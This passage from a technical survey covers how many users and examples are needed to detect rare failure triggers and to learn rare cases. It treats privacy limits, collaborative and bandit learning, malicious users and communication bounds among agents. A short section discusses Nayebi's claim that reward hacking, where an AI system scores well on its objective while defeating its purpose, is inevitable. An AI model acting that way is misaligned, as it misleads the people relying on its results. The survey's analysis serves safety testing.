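The bound is lower with 400 examples from 400 users than with unlimited examples from 100 users. Barreto and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of examples, their bound is lowest when each example comes from a newly drawn user.

This is only an upper bound, but the same limit appears in the exact variance of the average training loss, which is W/(N·m) + B/N. The second term does not shrink as m grows.

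Barreto and colleagues checked the pattern with simulated users, whose preferences were probably simpler than those of real users. Each simulated user liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length. The model's accuracy on 500 new users improved with the number of users in training, and 30 examples were enough to adapt it to a new user.

The mix of users matters as well as their number. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies users who all judge answers by the same features but weight them differently, with a learner that knows neither the features nor the weights. Kang's diversity condition requires the users' weights to span every direction in which a mistake about the features could change the best answer. When this condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Kang states that without it, every learner in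 a broad class has total regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The second half of this result seems to be empty under Kang's assumptions. If no user gives a feature any weight, a mistake about it cannot change any user's best answer. Kang also assumes a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best answers, which rules out borderline cases. Kang's theorem for previously collected data reaches its fast rate without the diversity condition, which also suggests this.

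Diversity among earlier users does matter for people who join later. If none of the earlier users cared about a feature, the learner has no evidence about it when a newcomer does. To prepare for every possible newcomer, a learner with J features needs data from at least J users with suitably different weights. It usually needs far more because, by the same exposure formula, a feature that only a share q of people care about requires a sample of about 3/q users.

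### Users whose records must stay private

A developer may promise users that no single person's record will noticeably change what the system learns. User-level differential privacy makes this promise precise. If two data sets differ only in one user's whole record, the probability that the system's output falls in any given set may differ between them by at most a factor of e^λ (the literature usually writes ε for λ). With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. The limit is the same whether the record holds one interaction or 10,000.

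When the trigger is rare, this promise hides the few users whose records could reveal a failure. As in the coupling argument, we can pair users across two worlds, one where the system is safe and one where it fails on the trigger. Users who are not trigger-prone have the same record in both worlds, so on average only about N·q records differ. Changing K records changes the probability of any verdict by a factor of at most e^(λK). If N·q·λ is small, a private tester therefore gives each verdict with nearly the same probability in both worlds, so it is often wrong in one of them. This means N must be at least of the order of 1/(q·λ), whatever the value of m.

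Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, prove a general version. If it is possible to pair the two worlds so that D records differ on average, the larger of a private test's two error probabilities is at least

0.45·e^(−10·λ·D)

With D = N·q and a 5% limit on errors, this gives N ≥ 0.22/(q·λ). For q = 0.0015 and λ = 1, the bound is 147 users, far fewer than the 1,996 needed just to include a trigger-prone user. The theorem's constants are loose because it must hold for every possible pairing with an average of D differences.

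A direct calculation does better here. Suppose that each record shows only whether the user met a failure, and that the tester has observed every trigger-prone user long enough to see one. In the safe world all records are clean, and the tester must answer "safe" at least 95% of the time. In the unsafe world K records differ, so privacy forces the tester to answer "safe" with probability at least 0.95·e^(−λK). Averaged over the random number K, this is

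0.95·[1 − q·(1 − e^(−λ))]^N

and it must be at most 5%. The table gives the resulting minimum for q = 0.0015. The last column is for a simple private test, which counts the users who met a failure, adds random noise of typical size 1/λ (from a Laplace distribution) and calls the system unsafe if the result exceeds ln(10)/λ.

| Privacy level λ | Users every test needs at least | Users enough for the noisy count |
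|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1,962 | 1,996 |
| 1 | 3,104 | 4,855 |
| 0.1 | 20,626 | 32,260 |
| 0.01 | about 197,000 | about 309,000 |

Without privacy, the last column is for a tester who raises the alarm at the first failure. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has enough users for even the strictest level, but a hospital that tests an assistant on 5,000 patients cannot go much below λ = 1.

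### When longer records help a private learner

Longer records are more useful if every user's data bear on the same question. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider users who compare pairs of answers, all according to the same k unknown weights. They state that any private learner's expected error in the weights is, for some true weights and up to constant factors, at least

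k/√(N·m) + √k/(√m·N·λ)

(The second denominator here follows the theorem; the paper's introduction prints it differently.) The first term is the ordinary statistical error, and the second is the error added by privacy. Both fall as m grows. At a fixed accuracy, going from one comparison per user to 100 cuts the number of users needed by a factor of 100 for the first term and ten for the second.

Whether a learner gets these savings depends on its method. Randomised response, a standard technique, protects preferences by flipping some of them at random. To protect a whole record of m preferences, it has to divide λ among them. With λ = 1, it leaves 73% of preferences unflipped if each user gives one, but only 50.25% if each gives 100, which is barely distinguishable from coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues' bound on its error therefore grows with √m. Their own method combines each user's data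 before adding noise, so its error falls as m grows, but the error they guarantee is still about k times larger than the privacy term in the lower bound.

Zhang and colleagues hide only the preferences and treat the prompts as public. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) also protects the prompts and answers, but its guarantee applies to each record separately. For a user with 100 records, the guarantee weakens from λ to 100λ.

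The √m saving is quite general. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) shows how to convert any method that protects single examples into one that protects whole users. The part of the user count due to privacy falls by a factor of about √m, and the rest falls by a factor of m. The conversion allows a small probability of exceeding the privacy limit, and it is too slow to run on large problems. It also still requires a minimum number of users, on the order of 1/λ up to logarithmic factors, that does not depend on m.

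If the privacy limit must hold without exception, the minimum can be much higher. Ghazi and colleagues consider a learner that has to find a rule with error at most ε, where some rule in a known class is perfect. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

R/λ + R/(λ·ε·m)

users. Here R, the representation dimension, is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate rules it takes to approximate every rule in the class. With R = 10, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 10,100 users with one example each and 200 users with 100 examples each, but never fewer than 100.

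Suppose that the learner must choose among M rules. On any fixed data set, it outputs at least one of them with probability 1/M or less. On data from a world where that rule is correct, the learner must output it with probability, say, two-thirds. Replacing all N records multiplies the probability by at most e^(λN), so N must be at least ln(2M/3)/λ. This explains the first term, and the argument holds however long the records are.

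In practice, often no rule fits everyone's answers perfectly. *Improved Bounds for Pure Private Agnostic Learning* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) studies learners that need only come within ε of the best available rule. Up to logarithmic factors, its method needs R/(√m·ε·λ) + d/(m·ε²) users, where d is the VC dimension. The second term is as small as possible, but the first is still larger than the best known lower bound. Li and colleagues also correct a claim by Ghazi and colleagues about learning cutoffs, and give a method that achieves the claimed result. Records longer than about 1/ε² examples per user, or 10,000 when ε = 0.01, do not reduce the number of users any further.

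All these savings assume that every user's examples come from the same distribution. When only 0.15% of users can meet the trigger, longer records help only until each of those users has met it, which takes about 20 interactions at s = 0.2. After that, only more users or a weaker privacy guarantee will improve the tester's chances.

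## Learning the right response to many different rare cases

A tester looking for one trigger can stop at the first failure. Teaching an assistant what to do is harder, because users bring it many rare situations that may each need a different response. One user asks about mixing two medicines, another smells gas, and a third wants to hide money from a spouse. If learning the right response to one situation doesn't help with the others, the number of examples needed grows with both the number of situations and their rarity.

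### One common input and many rare ones

*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) gives the classic proof. The learner receives random inputs, each with the correct yes/no response, such as whether to help or decline. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future inputs. The class of possible rules has VC dimension d, so there are d inputs for which every combination of responses is possible.

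One of these inputs is common, with probability 1 − 8ε. The other d − 1 are rare, each with probability 8ε/(d − 1). The learner may know all of this in advance and has to learn only the right responses to the rare inputs. The proof has four steps.

1. Let a fair coin decide the right response to each rare input. A learner that has seen at most half of the rare inputs has no information about the others, so any answer it gives there is wrong half the time. On average it is wrong on at least (d − 1)/4 rare inputs. Each has probability 8ε/(d − 1), which makes the expected error at least 2ε.
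2. The rare inputs can contribute at most 8ε to the error. An average of 2ε under a ceiling of 8ε means that the error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7.
3. After n = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, the learner expects (d − 1)/4 examples of rare inputs. To have seen more than half of the rare inputs, it must have received at least twice that number. The chance of this is at most exp(−(d − 1)/12), which is never above 92%.
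4. So with probability at least 8% the learner has seen at most half, and it then fails at least one time in seven. The overall failure rate is above 1%. This is an average over the coin flips, so at least one fixed set of right responses is as bad.

Any learner with ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 0.01 therefore needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, however much computing power it has.

With 100 rare cases and ε = 0.01, each case has a probability of 0.08%, and the bound is 313 interactions. With this many cases, the chance in step 3 is below 0.1%, so the bound holds for any δ up to about 14%. The table assumes a learner that remembers every case it has seen and guesses on the rest.

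| Interactions | Rare cases seen, on average | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 22 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 1.8% |
| 2,300 | 84 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.97 | 0.001% |

An error of at most 1% allows 12 wrong cases. Staying within that limit with 95% probability takes about 2,300 interactions. No learner can need fewer on this distribution, because it can do no better than guess on a case it hasn't seen. The constant 1/32 is therefore too small by a factor of about seven. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) improves it to 1/12 for δ up to 5%, which raises the proven minimum to 834 interactions. The paper gives each rare input a probability of 1/n, so the input appears once on average in n interactions and the learner misses it about 37% of the time.

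The order of growth, d/ε, is correct. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues recall that on the order of (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any learner whose rule fits all of them. In 2016 Steve Hanneke found a method that removes the factor ln(1/ε).

### Why two worlds give too little

Le Cam's two-point method gives a lower bound without the factor d. It compares two rules, which here agree on the common input and differ on a set of rare inputs with a total probability just above ε. Telling them apart is the same problem as detecting a single trigger of that probability, so for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the minimum is again 230 interactions.

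That figure is the same for one rare case as for 100. Even if the two rules differ on all 100 cases, the first example of any of them shows which rule is right. Comparing two worlds therefore can't give a lower bound above order ln(1/δ)/ε, the number of interactions needed to see a single informative example.

The coin flips in the 1989 proof create 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, one for each combination of responses. An example of a new case eliminates half of the remaining worlds but leaves every other case as uncertain as before. Assouad's method is designed for problems like this. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the combined bound as d/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε, up to constants. With 100 cases, the second term matches the first only when δ is around e⁻¹⁰⁰, so in practice the number of cases matters far more than the confidence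 level.

### Hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Users who dislike an answer seldom write out the correct one. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a drug trial during a pandemic. Each patient responds to exactly one of the available drugs, but the trial shows only whether the drug the patient received worked.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning*, prove a lower bound for every class of rules under this kind of feedback. For ε up to 1/16 and δ up to 1/4, the learner needs at least on the order of

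R + (A + ln(1/δ))/ε

interactions, provided A is above zero. R is the largest number of responses that could be right for any one input. A, the "anchored dimension", counts the wrong alternatives that the learner may have to rule out on rare inputs while some other input takes up the rest of the probability. For d unrelated inputs with q possible responses each, A = (d − 1)(q − 1).

The part of the bound that contains A requires at least A/(32ε) interactions, and it comes from the 1989 construction, with the same constant. When each case has two possible responses, being told that one is wrong reveals that the other is right, so A = d − 1 and the two bounds agree. If each of the 100 rare cases has five possible responses instead of two, A is 400 and the minimum at ε = 0.01 rises from 313 interactions to 1,250. A learner that tries the five responses in turn must meet each case 2.8 times on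 average before it knows the right one.

In the proof, each rare input has a probability proportional to its number of wrong responses. To bound the learner's success on one rare input, Zhang, Yang and Wang assume it already has the right responses to all the others. If the input has come up c times, the learner has tested at most c responses to it and can add one final guess, so it is right for at most c + 1 of the possible answers. After A/(32ε) interactions, it is still wrong on each rare input with probability at least 3/8. The expected error is then at least 3ε, and the error exceeds ε with probability greater than 1/4.

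Rarity matters only for alternatives that the learner cannot test on common inputs. Suppose an assistant must learn which of 20 house styles a company wants, and the styles differ in every answer. Any interaction can then rule out a style, so A is zero and 18 interactions give a 95% chance of success, however small ε is.

The obvious method guesses at random among K responses, so it learns a correct answer only about once in K tries. Hanneke and colleagues do better by halving the list of plausible responses in stages. Zhang, Yang and Wang refine that method and match their own lower bound at ordinary confidence levels, up to logarithmic factors. At extreme confidence levels, the bound can be far below the number of interactions needed. They construct two classes with the same A and R, where one needs on the order of A/ε interactions and the other A²/ε. In the harder class, the right responses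 all belong to one of many hidden groups, and a wrong guess is evidence against only the group guessed.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

A developer can instead show the assistant how people handled each situation. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study a learner that sees situations with a demonstrator's responses and gets no feedback on its own. It knows that one of N reward functions describes what counts as a good response, and it must come within ε of the demonstrator's average reward. Let Δ be a limit on how far that average falls short of the best possible. For some sets of N reward functions, every learner needs at least on the order of

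(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε + (Δ/ε²)·[ln(1/δ) + ln(1 + N·ε²/(Δ + ε)²)]

demonstrations.

If the demonstrator is perfect, Δ = 0 and only the first part remains. This is the same as the rare-case bound, because 100 unrelated yes/no cases give N = 2¹⁰⁰, which makes ln N 0.69 times the number of cases. Chakraborty and Ma derive the ln N term with Assouad's method and the ln(1/δ) term with a comparison of two worlds.

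The second part arises because one demonstration is no longer enough to identify the better response. Suppose a situation makes up 10% of interactions and has two possible responses, and the demonstrator picks the better one with probability ½ + 2ε/Δ, where Δ = 0.1. For ε = 0.01, that probability is 70%. A learner that picks each response half the time does 2ε worse than the demonstrator across all interactions, so it has to find out which response the demonstrator favours. A majority vote needs 17 demonstrations of the situation to get this right 95% of the time. At ε = 0.005, the demonstrator picks the better response only 60% of the time, and the learner needs 67 demonstrations, about four times as many. If the demonstrator always picked the better response, one demonstration would be enough for either value of ε.

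When the demonstrator's mistakes are confined to situations about as rare as ε, Δ is about ε too, and the two parts are of similar size. Noise is therefore most expensive in common situations where the demonstrator is only slightly better than chance. (The mistakes here are random. People whose ratings are all biased the same way on a rare set of inputs cause a different problem.)

The 1/ε² part disappears if the learner may give two or more answers and is scored only on the best one, because it can then offer both candidates without working out which is better. This helps a programmer who can run two pieces of code and keep the one that works, but it helps much less when the user can't tell which of two answers is safe. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an imperfect judge for later work.

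### Related cases

All these bounds rely on the cases being unrelated. The coin flips in the 1989 proof are independent, so knowing the correct responses to 99 cases doesn't help predict the correct response to the hundredth. Real cases are usually related. For example, someone who knows how to answer one question about an overdose knows a good deal about how to answer the next.

Having a short list of candidate rules can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. A rule with an error above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the right rule is on a list of M candidates, (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to eliminate all candidates with error above ε with probability 1 − δ. If one of eight general policies gives the right response to all 100 cases, 508 examples suffice at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, whether or not they cover most of the cases. If any of the 2¹⁰⁰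 combinations of responses could be right, the formula gives 7,231.

This is also why a high VC dimension does not show that a system will learn slowly. For a network with a VC dimension of one billion, the 1989 bound at ε = 0.01 is about three billion examples. Some set of right responses would take that many to learn, but it would have no pattern for the network to pick up.

Ben-David and colleagues calculate how many examples a learner needs when a general policy is only roughly right. Suppose the learner compares "always help" with "always decline" on K rare cases, where the right response varies from case to case and one policy is right slightly more often. The learner can memorise every case it has seen, but for the unseen ones it needs to know which policy is better. To come within ε of the better policy, it needs on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples at a fixed confidence level, up to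 logarithmic factors. For 1,000 cases, this multiplies 1/ε by 10, whereas learning every response separately multiplies it by 1,000.

### Fixed distributions and deliberate collection

The guarantee must also hold for every distribution of inputs, so the proof can make the cases rarer as ε shrinks. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) calls this very pessimistic, because the worst distribution may change with the sample size, while a real learner faces one fixed distribution. In the example with 100 cases of 0.08% each, the distribution is fixed and the average error is about 4%·exp(−n/1,250), which falls exponentially as n grows.

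Real situations, however, are unlikely to be equally common. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) contrasts the exponential curve for equally likely cases with the much slower power law that results from a "heavy tail" of rare situations. Suppose the k-th most common case has a probability proportional to 1/k². After 10,000 interactions, about 0.7% of new interactions still bring a case the learner has never seen, and it takes a million interactions to reduce that to 0.07%.

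Developers can often avoid the remaining assumption, that examples arrive at random. If they can list the 100 rare cases, they need only 100 expert answers instead of 2,300 interactions. If they can't list them but can search for unusual conversations, so that rare cases make up 80% of the training examples instead of 8%, about 230 examples are enough. Asking an expert only about new cases reduces the expert's work, but the learner still has to wait for those cases to turn up. It also has to wait for any case that nobody thought to list or search for.

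## One learner for users whose data or aims differ

The bounds for learning many rare cases limit the error averaged over all users' interactions. A user with unusual interactions can have a much higher error than this average, and the system may even fail that user every time.

Suppose 1,000 users use an assistant equally often. One is a pharmacist who asks about a dangerous combination of medicines in 30% of her interactions, and nobody else asks about it. The trigger rate is then 0.03% in the pooled data, 1,000 times lower than in hers. If the assistant always gets that question wrong and everything else right, its error rate is 0.03% across all users but 30% for the pharmacist.

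Setting a stricter target for average error can protect every user, but it takes many more examples. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, notes that a speech recognition model can be right on 99.9% of the data and still go badly wrong for 0.1% of its users. With 1,000 users, each user's data makes up only a thousandth of the total, so guaranteeing everyone an error of at most 1% requires an average error of at most 0.001%. The number of examples needed grows like 1/ε, where ε is the target error, so a learner that relies on the average needs 1,000 times as many examples as it would for an average error of 1%.

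### Learning one rule for everyone

In 2017 Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab, Ariel Procaccia and Mingda Qiao proposed collaborative PAC learning as a model of this problem. There are k users (or groups of users), each with their own distribution of inputs. A single rule, from a known class of VC dimension d, gives the right response to all users' inputs. The learner decides which user to collect each example from. With probability at least 1 − δ, what it learns must have error at most ε for *every* user.

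*Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) repeats an example from the 2017 paper, in which k hospitals with different patients all want to predict the same disease. If each hospital learns separately, together they need about k·d/ε examples, k times as many as a single hospital. Sharing can reduce this number because anything the learner learns about the rule at one hospital is also true at the others.

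Nguyễn and Zakynthinou found an efficient way to share at about the same time as Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*. The two methods are nearly the same:

1. Give every user a weight of 1.
2. Collect examples from a mixture of the users, in proportion to their weights, and learn a rule with a very low error on that mixture.
3. Test the rule on a small sample from each user, and double the weight of every user it serves badly.
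4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds proportional to ln k. The final system answers each input by a majority vote of the rules from all rounds.

The first mixture contains hardly any of the pharmacist's questions about medicines, so the first rule may well get them wrong. If that happened ten times and the other users were well served, her weight would reach 1,024 and she would supply about half of the next examples.

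The proof by Chen, Zhang and Zhou compares one user's weight with the total. Each rule has an error of at most ε/120 on the mixture, so users with an error above ε/12 hold at most 10% of the weight. Doubling their weights raises the total by at most 10% per round. A user who failed the test in more than 30% of rounds would have their weight grow by an average of at least 23% per round. After 10·ln k rounds, that single weight would exceed the total, which is impossible. So for each user, at least 70% of the rules have an error of at most ε/4. The majority vote is wrong on an input only if many of these rules are wrong there at once, which happens on less than a fraction ε of the user's inputs.

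Each round takes about d/ε examples for learning and 1/ε per user for testing. With ln k rounds, the total is on the order of

(d + k)·ln k/ε

at a fixed confidence level. When k is no larger than d, this is about ln k times the cost of a single user, instead of k times.

### The minimum cost

Some of these interactions are unavoidable because one user may have all the rare cases, and the d/ε bound for unrelated cases then applies to that user alone. The rest come from having to check every user.

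Suppose each user has a 50% chance of having a personal rare input, which makes up 2% of that user's interactions, and a coin flip decides the right response to it. With ε = 0.01, a wrong response to this input breaks the guarantee. For a single user, 80 observations keep the chance of breaking it below 5%. With 1,000 users, a mistake on any one of them breaks the guarantee, so staying below 5% requires observing each user who shows no rare input 421 times. These extra observations produce a factor of ln k.

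Chen, Zhang and Zhou state a lower bound on the order of

max(d·ln k, k·ln d)/ε

The second term comes from the argument about checking users. It contains ln d because there are only d rare inputs to distribute when k is larger than d. The paper's construction gives the same rare input to several users, which seems to fail when k is much larger than d, because the learner can then learn the right response from any of them. The argument works if each rare input goes to only one user and the learner doesn't know which one.

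The first term, d·ln k, is more doubtful. When d is larger than k, the proof gives each user d/k rare inputs and lets the learner fail on each user with probability only about δ/k. Learning for one such user takes on the order of (d/k + ln(k/δ))/ε examples, so learning for all k users takes on the order of (d + k·ln(k/δ))/ε, which can be much smaller than d·ln k/ε. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) list the d·ln k bound as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, and Deng and Qiao (2024) still describe it as open in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*.

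The table compares the sample sizes needed for 1,000 users and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. The last column uses (d + k·ln min(d, k))/ε, which the arguments above support.

| VC dimension d | Learning separately | Shared method | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | 760,000 | 470,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 1.4 million | 790,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 70 million | 11 million |

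If the d·ln k term turns out to be unnecessary, a developer learning a very complex rule could add users while needing almost no extra interactions.

Constants matter here. Reaching an error of ε/120 in each of 69 rounds takes about 8,300 times as many examples as learning for one user, whereas learning separately for 1,000 users takes only 1,000 times as many. Chen, Zhang and Zhou did not try to optimise the constants in their proof, and they used much smaller ones in their experiments. These divided real data sets among four to 12 simulated users. Their method nearly always needed fewer examples than taking equal amounts from every user when the users' data differed, but equal amounts worked better when the data were divided at random.

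### Going back for more data

The method must be able to go back for more examples from the users it serves badly. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) show in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that a learner that fixes in advance how many examples to take from each user needs on the order of d·k/ε examples, which is no better than learning separately for each user. With r rounds of collection, the factor k shrinks to between k^(1/r) and k^(2/r), up to logarithmic factors, and about ln k rounds give the full saving.

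Their proof uses users who need different numbers of examples. Suppose there are 10,000 users, of whom one needs 10,000 examples, 100 need 100 each and the rest need one each. The learner doesn't know which users need more, and one user's data reveal nothing about another's. With three rounds, it takes one example from everyone, then 100 from each of the 101 users it still serves badly, then 10,000 from the last one, for a total of about 30,000. With two rounds, it has to skip a step, either by taking 100 examples from everyone at the start or by taking 10,000 from each of the 101 users in the second round. Either way, it needs about a million.

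A developer who trains on a fixed set of old conversations is like a learner with one round. The developer cannot count on the reduction in samples unless the logs already contain enough data from every unusual user.

### Wrong labels

The results so far assume that every label is correct. If no rule is right for everyone, the learner can only aim to come within ε of the best achievable worst-case error. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) and *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) show that on the order of (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, up to slowly growing factors. Learning for a single user already takes about d/ε² examples in this setting, so serving k users adds only about k/ε² more.

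Surprisingly, sharing can save less when the labels are only slightly unreliable. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, keep the assumption that one rule is right for everyone, but let each label be wrong with some probability below one half. For a single user, the cost still grows only like d/ε if that probability is fixed. For k users with 25% of labels wrong, every learner needs at least on the order of

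d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term is the number of examples needed to check each user. With perfect labels, the learner needs 299 examples without a mistake to be 95% confident that a rule's error for one user is below 1%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect rule disagrees with 25% of them, and the learner has to distinguish 25% from 26%. By the normal approximation, this takes about 20,600 examples per user. The learner can instead work out the right rule from that user's own data, which takes d/ε examples, but then it is learning separately for each user.

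With k = d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, shared learning needs about ten million examples, ignoring constants. That is a tenth as many as separate learning needs, compared with about a seventieth when labels are perfect. If d is below 1/ε (100 in this example), sharing does not reduce the number of examples needed. When the learner does not know how unreliable each user's labels are and must come within ε of the best possible error for that user, Hanashiro and colleagues prove that it needs on the order of k·√d/ε further examples. These become the larger part of the examples needed for checking once d exceeds 1/ε².

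### Users who need different rules

A hospital and a school may want different answers to the same question about medicines, and both may be right. This differs from people who hold noisy copies of one shared judgement, because here more data will not bring the answers together. Deng and Qiao suppose that g rules are enough to cover all k users, but the learner does not know which rule suits whom. (They write k for g and n for k.) At fixed accuracy and confidence, their method needs on the order of

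g·d·ln(k/g) + k·ln k

examples. For 1,000 users, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 5.3 million with ten rules and 24 million with 100, compared with 1.4 million for one shared rule and 100 million for separate learning. If every user needs a different rule, sharing saves nothing.

The method treats the user's identity as part of the input and looks for a combined rule, made up of g ordinary rules and a list that assigns each user to one of them. Deng and Qiao prove that even deciding whether any combined rule fits all the data is NP-hard when g is three or more, so no fast method is likely to work in general. If all users send the same mix of inputs and differ only in the right responses, a fast method exists that needs no more data. In that case, a rule learned from one user can be tried directly on the next.

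### Malicious users

Some users may lie to the learner. In Qiao's 2018 paper, a fraction η of the k users can send any examples they like, and the learner needs to serve only the honest ones.

A single rule for everyone is then impossible, even with unlimited data and only one liar. Suppose only two users ever send a particular input, and one labels the right response "help" while the other labels it "decline". One of them is lying, but the data are the same whichever one it is. The learner can still satisfy the honest user by giving each user a rule that agrees with their own labels. The liar also gets a system that follows their labels, so this guarantee does not limit the harm a malicious user could do with that system.

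Qiao shows that when each user can have a separate rule and k is at most on the order of d, learning takes on the order of ηk + ln k times as many samples as it does for a single user. With 1,000 users, ηk + ln k is about 17 if 1% are malicious and 107 if 10% are.

In the proof of the lower bound, malicious users impersonate an honest one. All the honest users but one send only a common input that reveals nothing. The remaining honest user has d unrelated rare inputs, as in the d/ε bound. Each of the ηk malicious users sends the same kinds of input but labels them by its own random rule. The learner cannot tell which of these ηk + 1 users is honest, so it has to learn all their rules, and each rule takes d/ε interactions.

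Qiao's method comes close to this minimum by looking for a large group of users whose data all fit one rule. It gives that rule to every user it works well for, then repeats the search among the rest. Once malicious users could make up more than about a tenth of those left, it learns a separate rule for each remaining user. The search goes through an exponential number of possible groups, and Qiao conjectures that no fast method can get by with much less than k times the data needed for a single user when the number of malicious users grows with k. A developer with many users may therefore have enough data to learn despite the malicious users, but not enough computing time to run the search.

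### Measuring the error in every environment

A tester who only wants to measure how often a finished system fails for each group of users, or in each of k environments, may have no shared rule to learn. Wu and colleagues prove their bound of order k/ε² for unconnected environments by making each environment a single input and setting its failure rate to ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε with a coin flip. However the tester divides n tests, some environment gets at most n/k of them on average, and finding its rate takes on the order of 1/ε² tests. For ε = 0.01, the two rates are 52% and 48%, and telling them apart with a 5% error rate takes about 1,690 tests per environment, or about 1.7 million for 1,000 environments.

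Wu and colleagues add that estimating only the worst environment's failure rate is no easier. Their construction does not quite show this, because it sets each environment's rate by a coin flip. With many environments, at least one almost certainly has the higher rate, so the tester can report that rate without running any tests. A small change fixes this. If the rate is 48% everywhere, except perhaps in one unknown environment where it is 52%, the tester has to check them all.

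These rates near one half take the most tests to measure, and a safety tester usually hopes for rates near zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 53,000 tests per environment are enough to estimate the failure rates in all 1,000 environments at once to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, whatever the rates are. If the system never fails, 986 tests per environment are enough to show, with the same confidence, that no failure rate is above 1%. The total is still nearly a million tests, because the absence of failures in one environment is no evidence about another.

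### How much agents must tell one another

Users can also differ in what they want a system to achieve. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes for N agents, some human and some AI, to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states, such as a prompt with its context. The agents have different initial beliefs about the state and different private information.

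In the simplest version, the agents take turns announcing the value they expect. After each message, the listeners rule out every state in which the speaker would have announced something else. The agents agree when, for each objective, their expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and initial beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits. With ten agents, five objectives and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,300 bits, ignoring constants. Nayebi also gives a method that reaches agreement after at most on the order of

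M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. In the same example with δ = 0.05, the second term is 5·10¹⁵, so the method's guarantee is a very long way from the lower bound. Nayebi calls the bounds closely matching for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first settle on common initial beliefs and no single bit changes the likelihoods by more than a fixed factor. The lower bound for this class is M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. It does grow in proportion to D, like the first term of the guarantee.

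Rare hazards affect these bounds through D. Recording whether a particular hazard is present can double the number of states, and recording 20 such yes/no conditions can multiply it by about a million. The bounds do not depend on the hazard's probability, so a hazard that arises once in 100 interactions adds as much to D as one that arises once in a billion. In the bounds on testing and learning, by contrast, that probability largely determines the number of interactions needed.

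The number of states, D, matters only because the agents start with different beliefs. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents with the same initial beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of D.

A message count can't be converted into a sample count. A tester who has run 2,995 interactions without a failure can report the result to a colleague in one bit. Two agents who both start out convinced that a trigger is harmless agree without exchanging any messages, even if they are wrong, because Nayebi's criterion compares their expectations only with one another, not with what the system does. Agents who also need to be right must still collect the observations.

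One of Nayebi's results does concern the number of samples. In it, agents with limited computing power estimate one another's beliefs by drawing simulated states from them. For some pairs of agents whose beliefs differ by only ν, the methods that Nayebi studies need on the order of 1/ν draws before the first message. The same law holds for a rare trigger, but these draws use computing time instead of interactions with users. If ν is e^(−D), where D is the number of states, 20 states require about 485 million draws.

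From this, Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated objective but defeats its purpose, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem shows only that random sampling can miss sufficiently rare states, not that a system would exploit them. Nayebi recommends focusing the sampling on the states that matter most for safety, which avoids the problem if those states are known.

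## Learning from feedback that can mislead on a rare set of inputs

The bounds on learning rare cases mostly assume that the learner is told the right response when it encounters one, apart from random mistakes. Many AI assistants instead learn from pairwise ratings. People choose which of two answers they prefer, the developer trains a reward model on their choices, and the assistant learns to give answers that this model scores highly. On some inputs, raters may tend to prefer the worse answer, for example when a confident but wrong medical answer sounds better than a cautious and correct one.

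Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, compares such ratings to a compass that points the wrong way in certain regions, and uses the two-point method to bound how much a learner must lose because of them. The bound is useful, but it does not support either conclusion in the paper's online abstract: that the learner needs "exponentially many samples", and that an oracle that flags the misleading inputs overcomes this barrier.

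### The bound in steps

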